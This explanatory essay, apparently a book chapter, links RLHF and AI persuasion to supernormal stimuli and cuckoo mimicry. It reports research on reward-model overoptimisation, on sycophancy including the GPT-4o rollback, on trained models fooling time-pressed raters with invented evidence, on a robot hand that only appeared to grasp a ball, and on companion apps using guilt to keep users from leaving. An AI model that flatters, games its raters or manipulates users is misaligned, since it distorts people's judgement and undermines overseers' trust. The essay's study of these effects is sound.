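A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. To train it on human approval, developers have the model produce two or more answers to a question, and a rater picks the one they prefer. Raters are slow and expensive, so developers use their choices to train a second program, called a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Developers can then generate many answers and keep the one with the highest predicted rating, a method called best-of-*n* sampling. Or they can use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer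 become more likely.

Training on human approval resembles the way hosts select cuckoo eggs. Answers vary, raters prefer some to others, and the features they prefer become more common. Suppose raters compare a correct but hesitant answer with a wrong but confident one, and choose the correct one only when they check the facts. If they check fewer than half of such pairs, the wrong answer wins more often, and training favours confidence over accuracy without anybody intending it.

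A warbler that accepts a cuckoo's egg loses its brood, so selection favours warblers that reject such eggs. The main difference in AI training is that a rater who picks a wrong answer usually loses nothing, and the reward model learns to repeat the mistake. Developers therefore have to make the ratings more accurate themselves, for example by giving raters more time or scoring answers against known facts.

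### When the score keeps rising and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the quality of answers when developers optimize too strongly for a predicted rating. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then selected answers that a smaller model scored highly and checked how the large one scored them. As they selected more strongly, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

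For best-of-*n* sampling, they found that true quality followed the curve

*R* = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*).

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally produce. The constant *α* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *β* sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement as *d* grows. Quality peaks at *d* = *α* / (2*β*). Beyond *d* = *α* / *β*, the answers are worse than with no selection at all.

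The value of *d* depends only on *n*, the number of answers to choose from, through *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The table uses this formula with the illustrative values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | *d* | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and his co-authors chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it on 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a slightly different curve that also rose and fell.

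Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because selection pushes answers outside the range the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training examples, the model may score very long answers highly even when the extra length no longer helps. Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If the score were true quality plus an independent error that varied just as much, about half of any gain in the score would be a gain in quality, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but would not fall.

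This is similar to the gull's preference for oversized eggs. In both cases a rule works within the normal range, and nothing has corrected it beyond that range. The curves describe different things, though. The gull's response, which keeps rising with egg size, corresponds to the reward model's score, and the fall in true quality corresponds to the harm a gull would suffer from sitting on a wooden egg.

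The receiver that errs here is also a program rather than a person. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* gives two examples of answers that exploit a reward model. One repeats rare text fragments that raise the score, which no reader would like. The other is wordy and confident without being more helpful, and a human rater might well prefer it too. So a reward model can mispredict raters' judgments, and those judgments can themselves be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the first kind of error, but only the second concerns human trust. In an experiment that OpenAI described in 2017, raters judged video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it.

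Developers can reduce the first kind of error by collecting more ratings, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a limit on how much a given number of comparisons can improve true quality. Up to a constant, this limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the improvement were exactly proportional to that quantity, doubling the improvement possible with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The formula fitted well in their experiments, which used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, though a plain logarithm often fitted almost as well. They too used a large model in place of human raters, so more data of this kind would not correct a mistake that the raters keep making.

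### Honest non-signals

Even a perfect reward model would favour whatever raters respond to, including cues that mean less in a machine than in a person. Maynard calls some of these cues "honest non-signals". A chatbot really is fluent and helpful, and it really has no personal stake in whether the user believes it. But in a person, fluency usually reflects knowledge, and patience with a stranger takes effort. A language model produces fluent, friendly text with almost no extra computation, whether or not the answer is right.

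Maynard uses "non-signal" to mean a feature that doesn't carry the information it would carry in a person. If developers trained a chatbot's warm tone for its effect on users, the tone would still be a signal in the broader sense that includes the markings on a cuckoo's egg.

People already discount many claims that are easy to make, such as an advertisement calling its product the best. Maynard gives three reasons why they may not discount a chatbot's manner in the same way:

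- The text looks as though somebody worked on it, so readers do not notice how little effort it took.
- The chatbot has no obvious motive, such as a salesperson's commission.
- It responds to the user's own question, which in a human conversation takes attention.

The second reason is the weakest, because the company that runs the chatbot does have a motive, and users can learn to suspect it. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others, since they use AI more and may be overconfident that they can catch its mistakes. He says nobody has tested the hypothesis directly and the evidence so far is only suggestive.

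Maynard's idea differs from mimicry because people can trust a chatbot while knowing that it is a program. It also differs from a supernormal stimulus because it doesn't require exaggeration. A chatbot no more fluent than an ordinary doctor could still mislead a patient who took its fluency as evidence of medical knowledge. Reducing a chatbot's cues to a human level should eliminate a supernormal effect, but on Maynard's account, people should still trust the chatbot about as much as an equally fluent person, even if it knew less.

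### What a supernormal effect would look like

A chatbot would be a supernormal stimulus for trust, as a giant egg is for an oystercatcher, only if people preferred it to a real expert. Preferring one chatbot to another would not be enough, nor would being persuaded more by a chatbot than by a conversation about something else. An exaggerated cue would also have to cause the preference, so that reducing the cue removed it. And the preference would have to hold whether or not the chatbot was accurate, because people who preferred it for being right more often would be choosing a better adviser.

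People's stated trust does not fit this prediction. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in several cultures where participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, although they changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. This is good evidence against a general preference for AI advice, but it also shows that stated trust is a poor guide to influence. According to the same paper, people quickly lose trust in an algorithm when they see it make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy, so accuracy matters to them when they can judge it.

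### Flattery

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, is a clear example of how training on human approval can reward wrong answers. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that five AI assistants consistently adapted their answers to users' stated views. In data used to train reward models, they found that agreement with the user was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. According to Maynard, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

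Raters made this choice only some of the time, so accuracy still counted. Training on approval was probably not the only cause of sycophancy, since Sharma's team found it in a model before its reinforcement learning began. Text written by people contains plenty of agreement and flattery for a model to imitate.

In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who received flattering answers from an AI were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

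This is good evidence that amplifying agreement increases trust. But the experiments compared a flattering AI with a less flattering one, so they do not show that people would prefer a flattering AI to a counsellor or a sensible friend. The 50% figure describes how often models agree, and plenty of people flatter more than average. It is also hard to tell which advice is accurate in a personal dispute.

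On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised users so extravagantly that many complained. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened another reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

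As in Gao's experiment, the measured score improved while something people cared about got worse. The complaints suggest that people like flattery only up to a point, just as the gull chicks preferred rods of medium thickness. But people who complain in public are not a random sample, and many users may have liked the update. A milder version might have drawn few complaints while still distorting people's judgement.

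### Wrong answers that look right

Raters can also approve a wrong answer because they fail to spot the mistake. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval, then asked people to judge the answers within 3 to 10 minutes. The training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. After the training, people accepted wrong answers to questions about a text about 24 percentage points more often, and faulty computer programs about 18 points more often.

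Some of the trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Others wrote programs that were hard to read, or that passed the simple checks people were likely to run. This looks more like mimicry than exaggeration, because the wrong answers succeeded by passing for right ones. As with cuckoo eggs, the receiver's checks determined which features the fake had to match. The time limit made checking harder, though many people who use AI at work probably check its answers just as quickly.

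A later experiment selected answers for their effect on people's opinions, which is closer to exploiting a receiver than selecting for approval is. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the reward model chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. With two freely available models, this increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive.

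Selecting for persuasion made the models only slightly less truthful. But the reward model chose from only a dozen or so replies, and much stronger selection might have had a larger effect.

### How AI compares with skilled persuaders

The reward-model test was part of a much larger project in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers compared the effect with that on people who had no persuasive conversation and, in two tests, with the effect of a fixed AI-written message. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the fixed message in one test and 52% in the other. Maynard cites the project as evidence that AI messages are more persuasive than equivalent messages written by people, but these comparisons did not include human-written messages.

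Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made the missing comparison between AI and human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a policy, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much the human persuaders shifted opinion compared with a neutral conversation, and how much more the AI shifted it than they did.

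| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

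In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Because people were giving away real money, it is less likely that they were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

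These results meet the first condition for a supernormal effect better than the sycophancy experiments do, because the AI competed against skilled people. But the debaters and canvassers were experts in persuasion rather than in the policies they discussed, so the results do not show that people would trust a chatbot over a doctor or an economist. Everyone also had to type, which is a disadvantage for people used to persuading others face to face.

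### More information, or only more claims?

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in less than a second. The debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The supernormal account predicts that an advantage will disappear when the amplified feature is reduced to a human level.

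The slower AI seemed more human to participants but persuaded them less, so the faster version did not succeed by passing for a person. Participants also rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, and about 7 points lower on how well it understood them. A confident tone doesn't explain the AI's lead over human persuaders, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than they did, and adjusting for its wording did not reduce its lead.

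A simpler explanation is that the AI gave people more reasons to change their minds. The 2025 experiments support this. Of the eight sets of instructions tested, the most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which made the models 27% more persuasive than when they were simply instructed to persuade. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. Across the 2026 experiments, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of people and AI systems.

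But the number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters, judging by their gains, made only 4 or 5, yet the two were equally persuasive. Each human claim may have had more effect, or the delay and shorter messages may have weakened the AI in other ways.

The accuracy findings make it harder to argue that people were simply becoming better informed. In the 2025 findings, 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised facts. In the 2026 findings, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were nearly as likely to suspect an accurate partner of making things up as an inaccurate one.

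The 2025 study found no evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, the researchers also found no sign that false claims helped after adjusting for the total number of claims. Falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

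Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why the number of claims might matter. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The first two are ordinary persuasion, and someone who hears 37 mostly true claims may reasonably change their mind more than someone who hears 12. Only the third resembles a supernormal stimulus, because people would be responding to the number of arguments rather than their quality.

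The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, but researchers could do so by adding claims that repeat the argument or barely support it. If people use quantity as a cue, this padding should persuade them almost as much as new evidence does.

Most of the effect of one conversation with the AI had faded when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. People who use a chatbot every day encounter its cues far more often, and these experiments did not measure how that affects their trust.

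## AI companions, synthetic images and the cues that hold attention

Companies can also adjust an AI system based on how long people stay or whether they come back the next day. The software records this anyway, and it is closely tied to income. Companion apps offer chatbots that play a friend, partner or fictional character. As De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) point out in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so they gain when people use them more.

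Selecting chatbots for how long people use them can favour different behaviour from selecting for rated quality. Suppose one chatbot solves a user's problem in 2 minutes and gets 9 out of 10, while another takes 10 minutes and gets 6. Selecting for time would favour the second, despite its lower rating. People also stay for reasons other than liking a chatbot, such as curiosity, annoyance or politeness. Return visits better show whether it still appeals once the novelty has gone, although people also return out of habit.

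### Messages that delay a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had a language model chat briefly with each app and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

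The audit does not show whether the companies intended this. Language models learn from fiction in which characters beg each other to stay, and a company that keeps whichever version users stay with longest could make these pleas more common without anyone writing them. Companion apps can avoid this, as Flourish does.

The researchers then tested the effect on 1,161 people, who chatted with a purpose-built chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary goodbye, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Pleading, complaining and pretending to grab the user's arm also delayed people, but for less time.

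In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing made participants more curious but no more likely to think they would enjoy continuing, so enjoyment did not explain the delay. Developers would therefore have a reason to choose this reply if they selected for time spent talking, but not if they selected for enjoyment. The promise worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it did not depend on a bond that took time to form.

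This resembles a sensory trap, because it normally makes sense to wait when somebody has something to add. It is not evidence of a supernormal stimulus, because the experiments did not include a person saying the same words, who might have delayed people just as long.

De Freitas and colleagues also had 1,137 people read one of these exchanges. Needy and coercive replies made readers more inclined to stop using the app, but replies that promised one more thing did not. If users leave apps that annoy them, companies have a reason to remove the needy and coercive replies but not the promise of one more thing, which held people longest.

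### The claim that companions are supernormal

Mishra (2025), in *Irresistible by Design*, argues that AI companions are supernormal stimuli that amplify the most appealing parts of human company: unconditional positive regard, endless patience and close attention. They are also agreeable and adapt to each user. Other accounts add that AI companions are always available and can remember earlier conversations.

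Attention and agreement fit the idea of a supernormal stimulus best, since human friends get tired, have problems of their own and sometimes disagree. Availability fits less well, because someone who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning may have no friend who is awake. Memory is not obviously exaggerated either, because friends remember things too.

Mishra draws on articles about the design of Character.ai, a companion app, and about the death of a teenager who used it. The design and the death are serious reasons for concern about the app, but they do not show that people respond more strongly to a chatbot than to a person.

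### Varying how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

The most informative experiment on these cues varied their strength in steps, as Tinbergen's successors did with model eggs. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a language model's internal activity as it writes. The vector made the model more "relationship-seeking": it joked, expressed emotion, claimed personal experiences and showed interest in the user. Multiplying the vector by a larger number strengthened this behaviour, and multiplying it by a negative number made the model colder and more formal.

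The five doses were −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At 0, people talked to the ordinary version of Llama 3.1, a freely available model. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up and 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, either emotional or political topics, and a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

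The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones in the main trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference (points) | Change in the difference over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Shrank |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | Shrank |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | No clear change |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Grew |
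| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only at the end |

Liking and attachment both peaked at a warmth of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, so the curve looks more like the gull chicks' response to rods of different thickness than the oystercatcher's preference for a giant egg.

The peak was above the level of ordinary models. Kirk and colleagues had another language model score the warmth of 100 AI models released from 2023 to 2025, and the typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28. Scores had been rising by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale, so new models were moving towards the peak. The experiment used only five doses, so the peak's position is imprecise. It also tested only one model, and people might score the warmth of the other 100 differently than the language model did.

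### Liking fades while attachment grows

In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. Developers who train a model on ratings of single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will value its warmth after a month.

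Sadness about the week's conversations ending, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the warmer models. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction research, which distinguishes liking an experience from wanting more of it. But most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the model, so they may have been reacting to that loss rather than becoming steadily more attached.

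The researchers also report that 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, because their liking fell over the month while their sadness at parting rose. That is less than the roughly 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, since sadness rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

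Warm models improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but this advantage also faded. After a month, they had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Memory made little difference to most results, which is evidence against it being one of the main amplified cues. Warm models seemed better at remembering earlier conversations even when they had no access to those conversations.

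### Lonely users and the effects of use

Companion chatbots offer something people value. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. Users also say they get comfort, advice without judgement and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations. In Kirk's sample, 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

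Heavy chatbot users often report worse wellbeing than light users, but this does not show that chatbots harmed them. People with fewer friends are more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company. If lonely people talk to one for ten minutes a day and others for four, use and loneliness will be correlated even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also assigned personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, people used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and text for 4.4.

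The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users who spent the same amount of time on it. Adjusting for time spent is awkward because the voices changed how long people talked. A revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more still had worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot they had.

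The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, so the link does not arise just because lonelier people signed up and talked more. But someone whose relationship ended during the second week might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT itself made people more or less lonely.

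In both month-long trials, changing a chatbot's manner had no detectable effect on loneliness. However, most participants talked for only a few minutes a day, so the results cannot rule out harm to the much smaller number of people who spend hours with a companion.

### AI images in social feeds

Engagement also determines which pictures spread on social media, since platforms tend to show people more of what others respond to. In the third quarter of 2023, one of the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook contained an AI-generated image and had 40 million views.

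*The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI-generated images on Facebook* (Dolan, 2026) describes Márk Miskolczi's study of 146 AI images and 9,082 comments. Common subjects were elderly couples celebrating anniversaries, nostalgic country scenes, and lonely or neglected people, such as a child whose birthday everyone had ignored. Many users replied with blessings or encouragement. Even crude images drew strong reactions if the story was moving, and earlier supportive comments seemed to prompt more.

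This looks like mimicry of a person in need, because people offered comfort to somebody who did not exist. But Miskolczi did not compare the images with real photographs of similar scenes, so his study cannot show which features caused the engagement or whether the AI images drew more of it than real photographs would have.

AI images could also become common without being more appealing. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) estimates that 12% of images in a set of election posts on X were AI-generated, and that 10% of the people who shared images accounted for 80% of the AI ones. If any picture has a 1% chance of becoming popular, someone who posts 100 easily made AI images has a 63% chance of at least one success, compared with 1% for someone who posts a single photograph.

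Advertising provides better comparisons, with mixed results. *AI in Disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-made and human-made ads from the same advertisers. MediaPost reports that people clicked on 0.76% of the AI ads they saw and 0.65% of the human-made ones, but that the two performed about equally under tight statistical controls. The AI ads that did best were those that did not look like AI, so looking artificial was not what attracted people.

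Other researchers have found that AI images can outperform human-made ones in advertising. NYU Stern describes experiments in which fully AI-made ads drew up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports that, in another campaign, a carefully designed AI system outperformed both human designers and an AI model optimised only for beauty. However, human-made ads are also designed to attract attention, so they are not a natural stimulus for comparison.

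*Pinterest Canvas* (2026) reports that product pictures with AI-generated backgrounds had an 18% higher click rate than the originals. The originals had plain white backgrounds, so a photographed room might have worked as well. The rate of clicks that led to a visit of at least 30 seconds rose by only 7.6%, which means a smaller share of clicks led to a long visit.

Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported in 2022 that AI-made faces looked slightly more trustworthy than real ones, but they did not compare real and AI pictures of the same person. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (Long, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did, using AI headshots and professional photographs shown to 817 American adults. Participants rated the AI pictures as higher in quality, but on average did not find the people in them more attractive or trustworthy. A better picture may therefore impress viewers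 without increasing their trust in the person it shows.

### When the word "supernormal" fits

Writers often call something supernormal because it is popular or hard to resist. In The Scientist, Barrett applies the term to junk food, stuffed animals with huge eyes, and diatribes about menacing enemies. The stuffed animals are a reasonable example, since they exaggerate a baby's features. But a product can also be popular because it is cheap, convenient or useful, and a chatbot may be all three.

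Research on AI companionship still lacks a comparison with people. Kirk and colleagues showed that people preferred a model somewhat warmer than ordinary models, but a kind friend might be warmer still. To place human partners on the same scale, researchers could have volunteers text with either a person or a chatbot, at the same hours and about the same topics. They could then increase one of the chatbot's cues at a time, such as how much interest it shows in the user, beyond the level any human partner shows.

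As with trust, the exaggerated version would be "supernormal" if people preferred it to a good human partner because of the exaggerated cue. The trial would need to run for weeks, since the appeal of warmth fell by more than half in Kirk's experiment. For images, the equivalent test would compare a photograph with AI versions of the same scene that exaggerate one feature, such as the size of a child's eyes.

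## Can people learn to discount these cues?

Inherited defences take many generations to spread, but a young fairy-wren can start mobbing cuckoos after one demonstration. People learned to distrust advertising over the twentieth century, and Maynard thinks they might learn to discount an AI system's manner in the same way.

Awareness of AI has grown quickly. About half of the British adults surveyed in mid-2024 for *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) had heard little or nothing about generative AI. In an experiment with British adults two years later, at least 98% of participants recognised that they were talking to an AI chatbot, whether or not it carried a label, but the chatbot still changed their opinions.

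### Labels

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such disclosure affects persuasion. They had 1,500 people chat with an AI that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

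Opinions moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and 13.1 points with one, but only 6.3 points when people could read the instructions. The instructions revealed a motive, while the label told people what they already knew. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that flagging particular tactics during a chat also significantly reduced how far a manipulative chatbot shifted people's beliefs.

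Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the effect of such a disclosure may weaken as people get used to it and depends on the campaign describing its purpose honestly. A deceptive campaign has little reason to describe its purpose truthfully.

Warnings seem to work less well against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk with a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot always took their side. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their moral trust in it by 0.18 standard deviations. The banner had no statistically significant effect on how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

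The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warning reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, and the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11. All these effects are small, and the experiment could have missed a slight benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling that none of the warnings reduced.

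Labelling a text as AI-written changes how people rate the text more than it changes their opinion of its subject. Wang and colleagues showed 3,861 British adults a news article about a universal basic income. Labelling the article as written by ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and made readers less interested in the policy, but had no significant effect on their support for the policy.

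In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments for one of four policies. The arguments raised support by 9.7 points on average. Almost 95% of people who saw an AI label believed it, yet their opinions changed about as much as those of people who saw no label. That result is consistent with a difference of up to about two points either way.

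An earlier review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes experiments in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated. These results need not contradict Gallegos and colleagues, because someone can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still be influenced by it.

A label can even increase trust. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 60 students at a high school in Henan, China. The students saw social media replies written by an AI bot and news posts with AI-generated images. A short label identifying the bot made students trust it more and made them more willing to interact with it. On the news posts, a short label lowered trust, and a longer, cautionary label made students less willing to share the posts.

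Perhaps the students valued openness in a conversation but wanted news to come with evidence. Only 54 questionnaires were usable, about 18 per group, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Every reply and image came from AI, so the experiment did not test whether labels would make students more suspicious of genuine replies and images.

Other research suggests that they can. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2024 that people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. In 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles that were all human-written. Readers who thought the set mixed human and AI writing distrusted the profiles they suspected were AI-written. Readers who thought AI had written every profile trusted them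 about as much as readers who thought people had written them all.

Putting warnings on some false headlines can also make people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings, as Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020. AI labels might have the same effect if readers assume that anything unlabelled comes from a person. Wang and colleagues found no increase in general concern about misinformation, but their participants saw only one article.

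### Spotting the fake

Without a label, most people are poor at recognising AI writing. Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2023 that 4,600 people judging online profiles were right only 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Participants treated first-person pronouns and family topics as signs of a human author. When the researchers used these cues to select AI-written profiles, readers judged those profiles human more often than profiles written by people. This is close to a supernormal effect, although readers were judging who wrote the text, not whether to trust it.

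People can learn better cues. In 2025 Jenna Russell and colleagues asked five people who often used AI for writing to classify 300 articles as human-written or AI-generated, and the majority vote was wrong on only one article. The AI articles came from newer models than those in the 2023 experiments, so better AI writing had not made detection impossible. But these five readers were experienced and took their time, so they are not typical of the public.

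Results for faces depend heavily on which program generated the faces. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on real photographs and faces from one of five generators. Participants then watched a short video and practised, learning either flaws common to several generators or flaws of the generator they were tested on. The table shows their accuracy when judging one image at a time.

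| Generator | Accuracy before training | Change after general training (points) | Change after specific training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% | +11 | +10 |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% | +7 | +14 |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72% | +5 | +13 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 89% | −7 | +8 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 78% | +1 | +12 |

Faces from the newest generators were not the hardest to detect, probably because they often looked too polished. But developers can train this look away, so it may not last. A deceiver can also generate many faces and use the most convincing one.

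General training did not help with GPT-5's faces and made people worse at judging Stable Diffusion's. Different generators make different mistakes. Mismatched spectacles were common in faces from the three older generators but absent from the researchers' samples of the two newer ones. Training on a specific generator worked better, but in daily life people seldom know which generator made a face. Reed warblers have a similar problem when they learn to mob one colour of cuckoo and then meet another.

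Five months later, 342 of the participants took another test, and their accuracy had not fallen significantly. The faces came from the same generator, so this shows that people remember the flaws but leaves open whether the lesson works on a new generator. Testing that would require training people on faces from one generator and then showing them faces from its successor.

The effects of other lessons have faded sooner. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons in telling AI images from real ones, across many subjects. Untrained Americans identified 61% of the AI images and 84% of the real ones. A lesson with example pictures raised detection of AI images to 74%, but two weeks later its advantage was no longer statistically significant. In a second study, the same lesson raised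 detection from 68% to 81%, and the benefit was still significant after two weeks.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons did not make people more suspicious of real images, but their tests to rule out a meaningful drop in recognising those images were inconclusive. In the first study, people who had seen the example pictures recognised 80% of real images, four percentage points fewer than the untrained group. In the second study, the same comparison showed almost no difference, but people who had learned through a game recognised 75% of real images, compared with 83% for the untrained group.

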